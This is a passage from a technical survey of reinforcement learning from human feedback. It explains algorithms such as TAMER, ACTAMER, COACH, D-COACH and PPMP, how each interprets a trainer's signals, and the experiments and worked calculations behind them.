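A simplified case shows why. Suppose the arm holds a good posture and the trainer approves once a second, or once every 200 steps. The average reward is 0.5/200 = 0.0025 per step, and the critic's estimate settles at 0.0025/(1 − 0.99) = 0.25. On a silent step δ is then −0.0025, but on a step with a key press it is 0.4975. The critic has nothing more to learn about this posture, yet every press still produces this large error. The actor attributes the error to the random velocity it drew in that 5-millisecond step, so the mean keeps jumping. If the same approval arrived as 0.0025 on every step,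 δ would be zero and the mean would not change.

Pilarski and colleagues therefore let each signal linger. The reward at each step was a fraction of the previous step's reward plus any new key press:

rₜ₊₁ = 0.01 rₜ + r_h

They chose the rate of decay by experiment, and with this change the agent learned. However, the published decay factor of 0.01 may be a mistake. It reduces a signal of 0.5 to 0.005 after one step and to 0.00005 after two, so the signal is gone within about 15 milliseconds. The stated aim was to bridge the gap between time steps of milliseconds and a person's response time of seconds. A factor of 0.99 would fit that aim much better, because it would leave 1% of the signal after 2.3 seconds.

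Whatever the rate, the signal is applied to steps after the key press, while the behaviour that the trainer judged came before it. To adjust the weights for earlier steps as well, the algorithm uses an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently active features. But the trace was multiplied by 0.3 at each step, so less than 1% was left after four steps, and a key press that comes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds late refers to something 40 to 120 steps earlier. The method can still work because the target posture changed only every ten seconds. For most of that time the arm was in much the same state when the signal arrived as when the trainer judged it, and the overlapping tiles applied the update to both states. With a car that had just reversed direction, the method would credit the wrong pushes, a mistake that TAMER's credit window was meant to reduce.

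Because the actor-critic agent treats the signal as a reward, it counts steps without feedback as a reward of zero, whereas a TAMER agent ignores them. A trainer who stops praising good behaviour therefore makes δ negative. Pilarski and colleagues saw this as an advantage because they expected σ to grow, and the agent to start exploring again, when a user's wishes changed and the old behaviour stopped earning approval. They conceded that an inattentive trainer could ruin a good policy in the same way. Their stopgap was to switch learning off after training, and they called the question of how best to distribute sparse human signals an open problem. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) describes a slightly modified version of the algorithm, in which each action changes a joint angle by a continuous amount.

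### ACTAMER: an actor trained on predicted feedback

The alternative was to keep TAMER's interpretation of the signal and replace only its search over actions. Vien and Ertel (2012) proposed this method, called ACTAMER, in *Reinforcement learning combined with human feedback in continuous state and action spaces*. A longer version, with T. C. Chung as an additional author, followed in 2013 as *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces*. ACTAMER can use any function approximator to model the trainer's feedback. According to the abstracts, a person successfully trained agents on two small tasks with continuous actions, Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart. The abstracts don't include scores, the number of trainers, the amount of feedback or the update rules.

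The general form of such a method follows from the Gaussian update. The steps below are the textbook version, with Ĥ as the critic. ACTAMER's two algorithms may differ in detail.

1. The agent draws an action a from its Gaussian actor and carries it out.
2. If a signal h has arrived, the agent assigns it to recent steps and fits Ĥ to it by regression, as TAMER does.
3. The agent computes Ĥ(s, a) − b(s), the predicted feedback for its action compared with a baseline, for example the predicted feedback for the mean action.
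4. It moves the actor's weights by α (Ĥ(s, a) − b(s)) ∇log π(a).

The critic is easier to learn here than in the prosthetic arm's method. Ĥ is trained directly on the trainer's signals, so errors in one state do not spread to others by bootstrapping, as they can with V. The actor can also learn on steps when the trainer gives no signal. A trainer who presses a key every two seconds rates about one in 13 of the car's steps, but Ĥ provides an evaluation for all of them. The agent can even use Ĥ to evaluate forces that it has sampled but not applied, which takes computing time but none of the trainer's time.

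All of this depends on the trainer looking ahead, as it did for TAMER. If a trainer approved only at the goal, the prosthetic arm's critic could in principle propagate that approval to earlier states, but with a horizon of half a second, it would not have reached states much before the goal.

Comparing all actions, as the earlier method did with three pushes, finds the one with the highest predicted reward. An actor only makes local improvements to its policy, so it can miss that action. When the car is at rest at the bottom of the valley, a trainer might accept a hard push in either direction and dislike coasting. Suppose approval has two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a width of 0.3. With σ = 1, the average approval is highest when the mean is zero, so the actor settles on random pushes centered on the force that the trainer likes least. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it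 cannot represent "hard left or hard right". Tile coding or a neural network does not help, because either one makes the mean a more flexible function of the state without changing the shape of the distribution.

### What a wrong critic does to the actor

Random errors in the actor's updates average out over many steps, but errors in Ĥ do not. Suppose again that the trainer's approval is H = 1 − (a − 0.6)², and that the agent has learned Ĥ = H + 0.5a, which overrates strong pushes to the right. The actor's average gradient is then 2(0.6 − μ) + 0.5. This is zero at a mean of 0.85 instead of 0.6, so the actor stays there however long it trains on this Ĥ.

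An error in Ĥ does no harm if it is the same for all actions in a state, because it then acts like a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. An error changes the expected gradient only to the extent that it is correlated with ∇log π, meaning that it rises or falls as the action moves away from the mean. An Ĥ that badly misestimates the size of the trainer's signals can therefore still train the actor correctly, which extends the observation from TAMER that Ĥ only has to rank actions correctly.

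The critic can exploit this by using ∇log π itself as its list of features. For the Gaussian mean, these compatible features are

ψ(s, a) = (a − μ)/σ² · x(s)

and the critic is Ĥ(s, a) = b(s) + v · ψ(s, a), with weights v. When the agent fits v by least squares to actions from its current policy, the remaining error H − Ĥ has no correlation with ψ, since otherwise a different v would fit better. That correlation is exactly what would have biased the actor, so the actor's gradient is correct on average even though Ĥ is not.

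In a single state, the compatible critic is a straight line. Fitted around a mean of 0, it has a slope of 1.2 and no peak, so a TAMER agent that maximised it would always push at full force. The line is sufficient for an actor, which only takes a small step in the direction of the slope, because 1.2 is the true average slope of the trainer's approval around that mean.

This requires feedback from the current policy, which changes with every update. If the agent fits the line once and then makes ten updates with a step size of 0.1, the mean moves from 0 to 1.2. That is as far above the best force, 0.6, as the starting mean was below it, so the trainer's approval is again 0.64. If the agent instead refits the line after each update, the slope shrinks as the mean approaches 0.6, and the mean is 0.54 after ten updates.

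Actor-critic methods therefore usually let the critic learn faster than the actor. The classic convergence proofs require the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's to shrink towards zero, so that the policy is almost stationary while the critic learns. In practice a fixed ratio is common, and on the prosthetic arm the actor's step size was a tenth of the critic's. Such a slow actor needs a lot of feedback from a human trainer. If refitting the line takes ten key presses, the ten updates above take a hundred and correct the force in only one small region of the state space. A faster actor needs less feedback, but its updates rely on a critic fitted to an earlier policy.

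The arm's critic had no compatible features, because it estimated only V(s) and relied on δ to evaluate actions. If its estimates are wrong by e(s), then δ is wrong by γe(s′) − e(s). The e(s) term depends only on the state the agent is leaving, so it acts as a harmless baseline. The γe(s′) term depends on the state the action led to, so an actor trained this way drifts towards states that the critic overrates, and stops only when experience there corrects the estimate. Later deep methods used a third approach, differentiating a neural feedback model with respect to the action, which makes the actor depend on the accuracy of that gradient.

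### Adding the task's own reward

An agent learns quickly from a trainer's feedback but picks up the trainer's mistakes and low standards, while an environment reward is accurate but slow to learn from. Knox and Stone tried to get the benefits of both by using Ĥ to guide the agent and judging success only by the environment reward. In the sequential version, a person trains Ĥ, which is then fixed while the agent learns from the environment reward. In the simultaneous version, the person can still give feedback while the agent learns from that reward.

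In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight sequential combinations on Mountain Car, and four did well enough to test further. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they named these four and tested them on a second task, balancing a pole. In the table, β is the weight given to Ĥ.

| Method | What the agent does with Ĥ | With continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from the reward R + βĤ | Works unchanged |
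| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to Q when choosing actions and when updating Q | Needs a search over actions |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only when choosing actions | Needs a search over actions |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual | Needs a search, or an actor trained on Ĥ |

On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa(λ) alone and following Ĥ alone, in total reward and in reward at the end of the run. Q augmentation did so only on the pole task, and earned significantly less than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best β the researchers tried. They concluded that Ĥ helps more when it affects the choice of action more directly and interferes less with learning Q. The ranking also held across a range of β values, which matters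 when tuning β is impractical. The evidence is limited because the pole experiments used a single Ĥ, trained by one of the researchers.

An earlier experiment shows how reward shaping, the obvious way to combine the two signals, can fail. In 2011, Knox and colleagues ran 120 sessions with two trainers, both co-authors, who stepped in for ten episodes at the start of learning, after 20 episodes or after 60. Action biasing ended up better than Sarsa(λ) at all three starting points. Reward shaping also improved the car's behaviour at first, but performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the trainer stopped and took about 100 more to recover.

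They attributed the collapse to bootstrapping. An agent that adds Ĥ to the reward also sums predicted approval over future steps, although the trainer has already taken the future into account. In their experiment, the task gave a reward of −1 per step without discounting, and Ĥ could be multiplied by as much as ten. A predicted approval of 0.5 could then add as much as 5 per step, so the car could gain by prolonging any approved behaviour instead of finishing. Action biasing uses only the immediate prediction, which amounts to applying a discount factor of zero to the trainer's signal while keeping the usual discount factor for the environment reward.

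Action biasing also worked with flawed models. Some of the trained Ĥs would have sent the car into an endless loop from certain starting positions, but when combined with Sarsa(λ), they did about as well as the others. When training began at the first episode, for example, the car took an average of 99 steps with the looping models and 98 with the others. Learning from the environment reward evidently corrected faults that the trainer had missed.

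The influence of Ĥ has to fade if the environment reward is to have the last word. In the sequential experiments of 2010 the weight shrank by 2% after each episode, which leaves 13% after 100 episodes. That schedule does not suit a trainer who may return at any time, so Knox and Stone made β depend on where the trainer had recently been active. Each feature has a trace eᵢ between 0 and 1, which rises while training goes on with that feature active and decays at other times. With features f scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weight in the current state is

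β = c · (e · f) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where the constant c is the largest weight allowed. With traces (1, 0.5, 0), a state with features (0.8, 0.2, 0) gets 90% of c, and a distant state with features (0, 0.1, 0.9) gets 5%. For action biasing in Mountain Car c was 100, so if Ĥ favoured one push over another by 0.5, that was worth 45 time steps in the first state and 2.5 in the second. A trainer could thus correct one part of the valley without disturbing what the agent had learned elsewhere.

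With this rule, both action biasing and control sharing collected more reward than Sarsa(λ) on both tasks, whether training began at the start or later, and almost twice as much even in the weakest case. But each condition had only three runs, one author did all the training, and the differences were not statistically significant.

None of these results carries over directly to an actor. Knox and Stone said in 2010 that their analysis did not apply to algorithms that search for a policy without learning action values, and the two best methods both choose the highest-scoring action from a list. According to the ACTAMER abstracts, Vien and Ertel studied sequential and simultaneous combinations for continuous actions, but the abstracts do not specify which of the four methods they adapted. Reward shaping, which has the worst record, is the easiest to transfer because it only changes the reward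 the critic receives.

The Gaussian update does allow a counterpart of action biasing. The critic learns V from the environment reward alone, and the predicted feedback enters only where the agent adjusts its actor:

w ← w + α [δ + β (Ĥ(s, a) − b(s))] ∇log π(a)

This keeps approval out of the bootstrapped estimates, but it is not equivalent to action biasing. When an agent chooses from a list of actions, removing Ĥ immediately restores the choice it would make from Q alone. In an actor, Ĥ has already changed the weights, so its influence remains after β reaches zero, and only further learning from the environment reward can undo it.

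In the sequential version, the agent can start reinforcement learning with the actor that the trainer has already taught, which is not possible with Sarsa(λ). The critic, however, starts with no knowledge of the environment reward, and Ĥ is little help. When Knox and Stone used the highest predicted feedback in each state to measure how good the state was, it had less effect than any of their other seven methods. They inferred that trainers' feedback is much more useful for comparing actions within a state than for comparing states. Until the critic has learned V, δ is mostly noise, and an actor that follows it can lose in a few episodes what the trainer taught it in ten minutes. Holding the actor fixed while the critic catches up avoids this, but the agent does not improve during that time.

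## What the signal means: reward, advantage or direction, 2012 to 2019

Suppose the car is pushing with a force of 0.3 when the trainer presses a key. The agent's response depends on what its designer took the key press to mean.

| Meaning of the signal | What the agent adjusts | What it adjusts it towards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of +1 | An estimate of value | 1 + γ · its own estimate for the next state |
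| Label of +1 on the action | Ĥ | 1 |
| Advantage of +1 | The actor | No fixed target: a force of 0.3 becomes more likely |
| Direction, "more" | The actor | 0.3 plus a fixed step |

Only the first target contains another estimate by the same learner. Between 2012 and 2019 researchers tested each meaning against what trainers actually do.

### Approval without end

Programmed rewards usually come with a discount factor of at least 0.9. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all designers who used human trainers had chosen lower factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, with TAMER at zero. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern before. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its time steps were so short that its discounting over real time still fit the pattern.

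Their explanation begins with trainers' tendency to approve more than they disapprove. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or the car, 45 gave more approval than disapproval in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more approval even though their agents could not clear ten lines per game.

A far-sighted agent can exploit this generosity. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each of the 20 steps on a direct route to the goal, where the episode ends, but the agent could instead follow a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of γ, the route is worth (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ) and the loop 0.5/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the route is worth 8.8 and the loop 5. At γ = 0.99, the route is worth 18.2 and the loop 50. The two are equal when γ is about 0.966. At γ = 1, the loop's value is infinite, so no bonus for reaching the goal could outweigh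 it. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits.

To test this on the car, they took the feedback models of 19 trainers from the 2009 study and gave each to a Sarsa(λ) agent as its reward function. The agents learned for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the goal. By the end of training, all 19 models led to the worst possible score with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. Yet every model's agent collected more predicted approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the failed agents, and each was looping through the same states.

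These 19 people had taught myopic agents, however, and might have treated a far-sighted one differently. So in a second experiment, trainers recruited online taught an agent that already used the discount factor under test. The agent had to cross a grid of 30 cells in at least 19 moves, and it planned using a known map and its current model of the trainer's feedback. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, split across five discount factors. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than agents with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but the difference from γ = 0.7 was not significant.

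The trainers adapted their feedback to the discount factor. Everyone who taught a myopic agent gave mostly approval, but most of those with γ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly disapproval, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, 35 of the 42 finished feedback models contained at least one positive circuit. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of approval to disapproval than any agent that did. The designer could remove these circuits by making both keys negative, but the trainer could then no longer mark some endings as failures and others as successes.

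Knox and Stone's remedy was to return the agent to the start when it reaches the goal, instead of ending the task, so that it keeps receiving approval and loses no reward by finishing. An extra reward of c per step then adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, and the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that ends after T steps, the same extra reward adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is larger for policies that take longer. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) described the first agent to learn from a trainer in this far-sighted way.

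*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reported the full comparison, with 107 trainers. Without an exit, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, but those with high discount factors had also learned something about the goal itself. Of 19 agents successfully trained with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells off the best route, and nine still found it after the researchers blocked that route. Only one of 14 agents trained with γ = 0.9 managed the detour, and none did with a lower value. The result for the ten cells may come partly from practice, because agents with different discount factors may have visited those cells to different extents.

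The grid had only 30 cells, so the agent could update each cell's value 40 times per move. An agent cannot do this in a continuous state space and has to concentrate on states near its own path. When Knox and Stone gave the agent a planner that did so, it needed a median of 250 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the full sweep. All estimates started at zero and most feedback was positive, so the states that the agent updated most often came to look the most valuable, and it kept returning to them. Removing the exit does not fix this. Knox and Stone's advice to act myopically in tasks that end at a goal therefore applies more readily to the car and the arm than their success with far-sighted learning does.

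### Why myopic learning is ordinary regression

A far-sighted agent may loop if looping maximises the trainer's approval. It may also fail to find the behaviour that maximises approval, or any other, because its estimates never converge.

A standard two-state example has one weight, w. State A has a feature of 1 and state B a feature of 2, so the agent estimates their values as w and 2w. A leads to B, B ends the episode, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and the agent updates only in state A. The target is 0.99 · 2w, which is larger than the estimate w, so each update raises w by 9.8%, and this raises the target too. After 50 updates w has passed 100 and is still growing.

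Three ingredients combine to produce this growth, and removing any one of them stops it:

- Function approximation ties the two estimates together. In a table, changing the value of A would leave the value of B alone.
- Bootstrapping puts the estimate for B into the target for A. With γ = 0 the target is the reward itself, and w shrinks by 10% per update.
- Off-policy training updates A without B. An agent that learned from every step it took would also update B, where the error is −2w, and each pass through both states would multiply w by about 0.66.

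An agent with a human trainer has strong reasons to train off-policy. Key presses are scarce, so the agent benefits from storing them and learning from them again, but the stored examples come from earlier policies that visited states in different proportions. Continuous states also force the agent to use function approximation. It can give up only bootstrapping without losing much, provided that the trainer's feedback already accounts for the later consequences of each action.

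With γ = 0, the action-value function equals the trainer's reward function, and learning it is regression on a list of examples. The target for each example is a number that the trainer supplied, so it does not change when the weights do. If the examples come from an old policy, the model may be inaccurate for the states and actions that the current policy reaches, but its own predictions cannot raise its targets. A linear model with a small enough step size settles near the least-squares fit. Neural networks also have fixed targets, but they are not guaranteed to find the best fit. Knox and Stone point out that the designer can also use the tools for choosing between regression models, which are more established than those for value functions.

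To get this stability, the trainer has to judge the agent's behaviour in every kind of situation. The argument also depends on H staying the same over time. If a trainer gives the same push +1 early in the session and −1 later, regression will fit a value in between, which the trainer never meant.

### The same step after a different history

Knox and his colleagues conjectured in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three, learned which kind of dog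 they had, and rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. Everyone watched three walks. One group first saw two bad walks, another saw two that were all right, and the third saw two good ones. The last walk was always the detour, and the researchers compared how the three groups rated its first step, which was the same for all of them.

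| First two walks | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The first group differed significantly from each of the others, so people judged the same action in the same state differently depending on the dog's history. No single function H(s, a) fits these ratings. Tiredness could explain earlier reports that trainers press fewer keys as a session goes on, but it would not turn a negative rating positive.

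MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles an action's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose a state offers three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +5, and the trainer should praise it. When the agent has learned to take the best action nearly always, the middle one's advantage falls to about −5, and the trainer should object to it. Praise for the best action shrinks from 10 towards zero as the agent adopts it. Animal trainers likewise deliberately reward improvement, give larger rewards for larger improvements, and taper the rewards.

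The ratings only partly fit this account. For the steady dog, which had always taken the detour, taking it again has an advantage of about zero, yet people rated it −18.3. A good dog that slipped back to the detour should have received the lowest ratings, but its mean rating was slightly, though not significantly, higher than the steady dog's. Participants had seen the better route and may have judged the steady dog partly against it. The experiment shows that ratings depend on the policy, but not whether they equal the advantage.

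### COACH: the trainer in place of the critic

If trainers already supply the advantage, an actor-critic agent does not need a critic to estimate it. MacGlashan and colleagues called the resulting algorithm Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. Its basic step is the usual actor update, with the trainer's feedback f in place of the critic's evaluation, so the agent does not have to fit Ĥ or bootstrap a value. When the trainer gives no feedback, f is zero and the step leaves the policy unchanged.

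In real time, a signal comes late and may refer to more than one action. COACH handles both with an eligibility trace e, which it updates at every step:

e ← λe + ∇log π(aₜ₋d | sₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + α f e

Here θ are the parameters of the policy π. The delay d skips the steps that are too recent for the trainer to have reacted to, and λ sets how quickly the weight of older steps decays. The agent can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer's choice of signal determines which one it uses.

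The convergence claim relies on a known theorem about policy gradients. If the trainer's average signal for action a in state s equals Qπ(s, a) − v(s), where v may be any function of the state, then the basic update follows the gradient of the discounted return and leads to a local optimum. The advantage satisfies this condition with v = Vπ, and Qπ satisfies it with v = 0. The theorem also requires the agent to act by its current policy and to learn from states in proportion to how often that policy visits them. To give a signal that meets the condition exactly, the trainer would need access to the agent's action probabilities, which in practice people guess from its behavior.

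Because v(s) acts as a baseline, a trainer who is uniformly harsher on a dog with a good record does no lasting harm to learning under COACH, whereas regression would mix the harsh and mild ratings together. COACH depends on the trainer getting the differences between actions right, but the dog experiment measured the rating of only one action. The experiment therefore gives a reason to distrust a fixed H, but it does not confirm that trainers give the feedback COACH requires.

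The researchers compared three learners in a simulated grid with three rules for generating feedback, and ran each combination 99 times.

| Feedback rule | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 | Simplified TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal and in forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail | Poor with λ = 0, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| +1 for every correct action | Failed by looping | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
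| Advantage under the current policy | 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. In the second row, Q-learning fell into the loops that Knox and Stone had described. The last row is weaker evidence about TAMER than it seems, because it comes from a simplified version of the algorithm that added each signal to a running total for that action. Knox and Stone's version moves its prediction towards the signal, so its predictions cannot grow without limit.

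MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose one of five discrete actions, which were to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The policy used hand-made image features of a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. One of the researchers used a game controller to send rewards of −1, +1 or +4, and taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. For the most elaborate behaviour, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave it +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

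The +4 key used a trace with λ = 0.9999. At 33 milliseconds per step, an action kept 70% of its weight after two minutes, so a trainer who pressed the key in effect praised everything the robot had done in the session. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved in under half a second. The robot's update also changed the preference for each action directly, a common variant to which the convergence argument does not strictly apply.

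TAMER, with the same features, learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several skills, and it kept forgetting. MacGlashan and colleagues traced one case of forgetting. They had used a burst of reward presses to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and the presses added up to a large label. Later they praised it once for staying still, and it drove off. The single +1 was smaller than TAMER's prediction, so regression lowered the prediction for staying still until moving forward scored higher. With COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

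The TurtleBot made around 3,600 decisions in two minutes of training, more than the robot Nexi made in the 27 minutes of active training that Knox and colleagues needed in 2013 to teach it to approach an object. Nexi made only about 650 to 1,100 decisions because it held each action for 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. The trainers in both cases were researchers who knew the algorithm.

COACH's formula would work unchanged with continuous actions, since a Gaussian actor also has a gradient of log π, but none of these experiments tried it. With seven joints, the agent would have to infer from one number which of seven random deviations had been good.

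### "More" or "less" instead of "good" or "bad"

Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar had published a different method with the same abbreviation, COACH (COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans), in 2015. They designed it for continuous actions from the start. For each dimension of the action, the trainer sends a signal h of +1 for "more", −1 for "less" or 0 for no advice. For the car, "more" means the force should have been further to the right.

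The policy is a linear function of the state's features, P(s) = θ · x(s), and outputs the action directly, with no random exploration. A correction does not reveal how large the error was, so the designer fixes a magnitude e in advance. The agent then treats h · e as the error and makes an ordinary regression step:

θ ← θ + α(s) · h · e · x(s)

With a constant step size, the action would move back and forth across the value the trainer wants. The agent therefore also learns a feedback model C(s), which predicts the next correction from the state alone, and uses its absolute value as the step size α(s). Suppose C moves a fifth of the way towards each new signal. After ten "more" signals in the same state, C is 0.89, and each signal shifts the action by almost the full e. Once the action is nearly right, the trainer alternates between "more" and "less", C settles within 0.11 of zero, and each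 signal changes the action only slightly. Unlike Ĥ, C never ranks or chooses actions. To handle late signals, the method uses TAMER's credit window.

Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018, *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*) replaced the linear policy with a neural network and called the result D-COACH. When a correction arrives, the agent labels the state with the action it took plus h · e, stores the pair, and trains the network on it. It also retrains on a random batch of stored pairs with each correction and after every tenth step. The published algorithm has neither the model C(s) nor the credit window. Its pole-balancing task ran at 22.5 steps per second, so a correction given 0.3 seconds late would have arrived about seven steps after the action it referred to.

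Replaying stored labels can pull the policy towards the wrong action. Suppose the car pushes with 0.2, the trainer wants 0.5, and e is 1, the value used in these experiments. The correction "more" then creates a label of 1.2, well beyond what the trainer wanted, and every replay pulls the policy towards it until the trainer says "less". Like ratings that depend on the policy, an old correction also refers to an action that the agent may no longer take. A small memory limits these problems, and the one used here held the latest 200 corrections for the pole and 1,000 for a simulated racing car.

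Even so, the memory helped a great deal in tests with a simulated trainer, which compared the agent's action with that of a good policy and sent the sign of the difference. Agents with a memory learned more when 20% of the corrections were wrong than agents without one did when all the corrections were right.

Ten people then trained agents on both tasks after about five minutes' practice on each. Balancing the pole takes one continuous action. Driving the racing car takes three (steering, acceleration and brake), and the agent's input is an image of the track, which a separately trained network first compresses. On both tasks the agents learned much faster than DDPG, the actor-critic method of Lillicrap and colleagues, which learned from the programmed score. On the pole task, agents trained by people did worse than agents trained by the error-free simulated trainer. An experienced trainer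 spent about 75 minutes training one racing agent, which averaged 903 points over repeated evaluations. The task counts as solved at 900, and the best competing method had scored 906. However, the 903 result comes from one agent and one expert, and the competing scores came from another publication.

### Corrections as a guide to exploration

An agent that learns only from corrections cannot improve beyond the errors its trainer can see. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) introduced Predictive Probabilistic Merging of Policies (PPMP), in which the agent learns from the environment reward with DDPG and uses corrections only to guide its exploration.

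At each step the actor suggests an action. If the trainer sends a correction, the agent immediately shifts the action in that direction, by a distance that depends on how uncertain the actor is. To measure this, the network has ten output layers, or heads, which give ten suggestions for the same state. If their variance is Σₚ and the assumed variance of the trainer's feedback is Σₕ, then

G = Σₚ / (Σₚ + Σₕ)

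and the shift is 0.25 + 0.5 · G of the whole range of the action. The idea is that corrections start large and shrink as the heads come to agree. But the published value of Σₕ is 10⁻⁸, which makes G almost 1 unless the heads agree very closely. If they differ by a standard deviation of 0.01, G is 0.9999, and it falls to one half only at 0.0001. For most of training, then, a correction moves the action by about three quarters of its range.

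A second network learns to predict the corrected actions, so one correction also helps in similar states. The critic compares the predicted action with the actor's own and picks the one with the higher estimated value, so the actor can take over once its actions are better than the trainer's advice.

This design again combines the three conditions that can together cause divergence: a bootstrapped critic, neural networks and data from actions that the current actor would not have chosen. Like DDPG, it computes targets from slowly changing copies of the networks, which dampens the feedback between estimate and target. Scholten and colleagues also worried that the predictor would make the agent's experience too uniform to learn from, so they added noise to its output and kept the predictor switched off for the first 1,500 samples.

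With a simulated trainer, PPMP learned faster and ended up performing better than either DDPG or D-COACH on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, driving the car out of the valley with a continuous force, and landing a simulated spacecraft with two engine controls. Wrong corrections hardly affected PPMP, while D-COACH failed when more than 10% were wrong. D-COACH had coped with 20% in its designers' own tests on other tasks, so its tolerance apparently varies with the task or the settings. The comparison is uneven because PPMP received the environment reward and D-COACH did not. That reward also explains why PPMP learned to land the spacecraft even when the simulated trainer could fly it but not land it.

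Three people completed four recorded runs with each method. PPMP reached high scores consistently, while D-COACH failed despite many corrections because the corrections were inconsistent. On the car task, some PPMP agents got worse after early successes, presumably because the participants thought learning was finished and stopped watching.

### What a direction is worth

Scholten and colleagues expected corrections to work better than grades, especially in larger action spaces. They cited a 2011 experiment by Suay and Chernova, but that paper's title refers to the size of the state space rather than the action space. Their own tasks had one or two action dimensions, and the racing car had three, so none of these experiments tests the claim.

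A calculation can test it under ideal conditions, in which the trainer makes no mistakes and the best change to the agent's action is equally likely to point in any direction. From a grade, the agent learns whether a random variation was better or worse than its usual action, and moves towards or away from that variation. From a correction, it learns which way to move in one dimension, and moves that way. The table gives the average cosine of the angle between the agent's move and the best one, which is 1 for a perfect move and 0 for a useless one.

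| Signal from the trainer | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 7 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| One correction, to a dimension picked at random | 1 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| One correction, to the dimension that is furthest off | 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| A correction to every dimension | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A grade becomes less useful as dimensions are added, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. But one correction to an arbitrary joint is no more useful than one grade. Corrections are more useful when the trainer knows which joint is most at fault or gives seven signals at once. An agent that fits Ĥ can also combine its grades, and seven accurate grades of sufficiently different actions are enough to determine the best direction for seven joints.

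Mistakes narrow the gap further. If the trainer sends seven corrections and gets each one right with probability p, the last entry in the table becomes 0.83 · (2p − 1). When 31% of the corrections are wrong, the seven together are no better than one reliable grade. Trainers make mistakes in grades too, but a correction requires them to know how each part of the action contributes to the result, not just to recognise a good result.

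Designers have therefore adapted the actions to what people know. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues gave the trainers of the racing car four keys that each changed two controls together. "Forward" meant more acceleration and less brake, and "left" meant steering left with less acceleration. The designers supplied these combinations and found that they helped human trainers. A Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot, needs a separate speed for each of its two wheels, and few people could say which wheel should turn faster in the middle of a bend. In *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), the trainer instead corrected forward speed and turning speed, and the program converted these into wheel speeds.

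Such a conversion is easy for two wheels but harder for an arm. A designer could let the trainer correct the position of the hand, but an arm with seven joints can put the hand in the same place in many ways, and the program would have to choose between them without the trainer's advice. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar found that people could correct an agent until it performed well on tasks they could not do themselves by remote control. Trainers must still know which way to correct the action, however. A trainer who doesn't know that the car in the valley must first back up the left slope will keep calling for more force to the right, whereas a trainer with an approval key may recognise the run-up as useful when the car happens to make one.

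## Neural networks as feedback models, 2017 to 2019

The car's state is two numbers and the prosthetic arm's is four, but a camera or a game screen supplies tens of thousands. Designers usually wrote a program to reduce such images to a few useful features, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the TurtleBot's pink ball. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), used a neural network to extract the features instead. Its agent learned to play the Atari game Bowling with only the screen as input. The agent's state was the two latest greyscale frames, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in all.

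### Why pixels are hard to learn from

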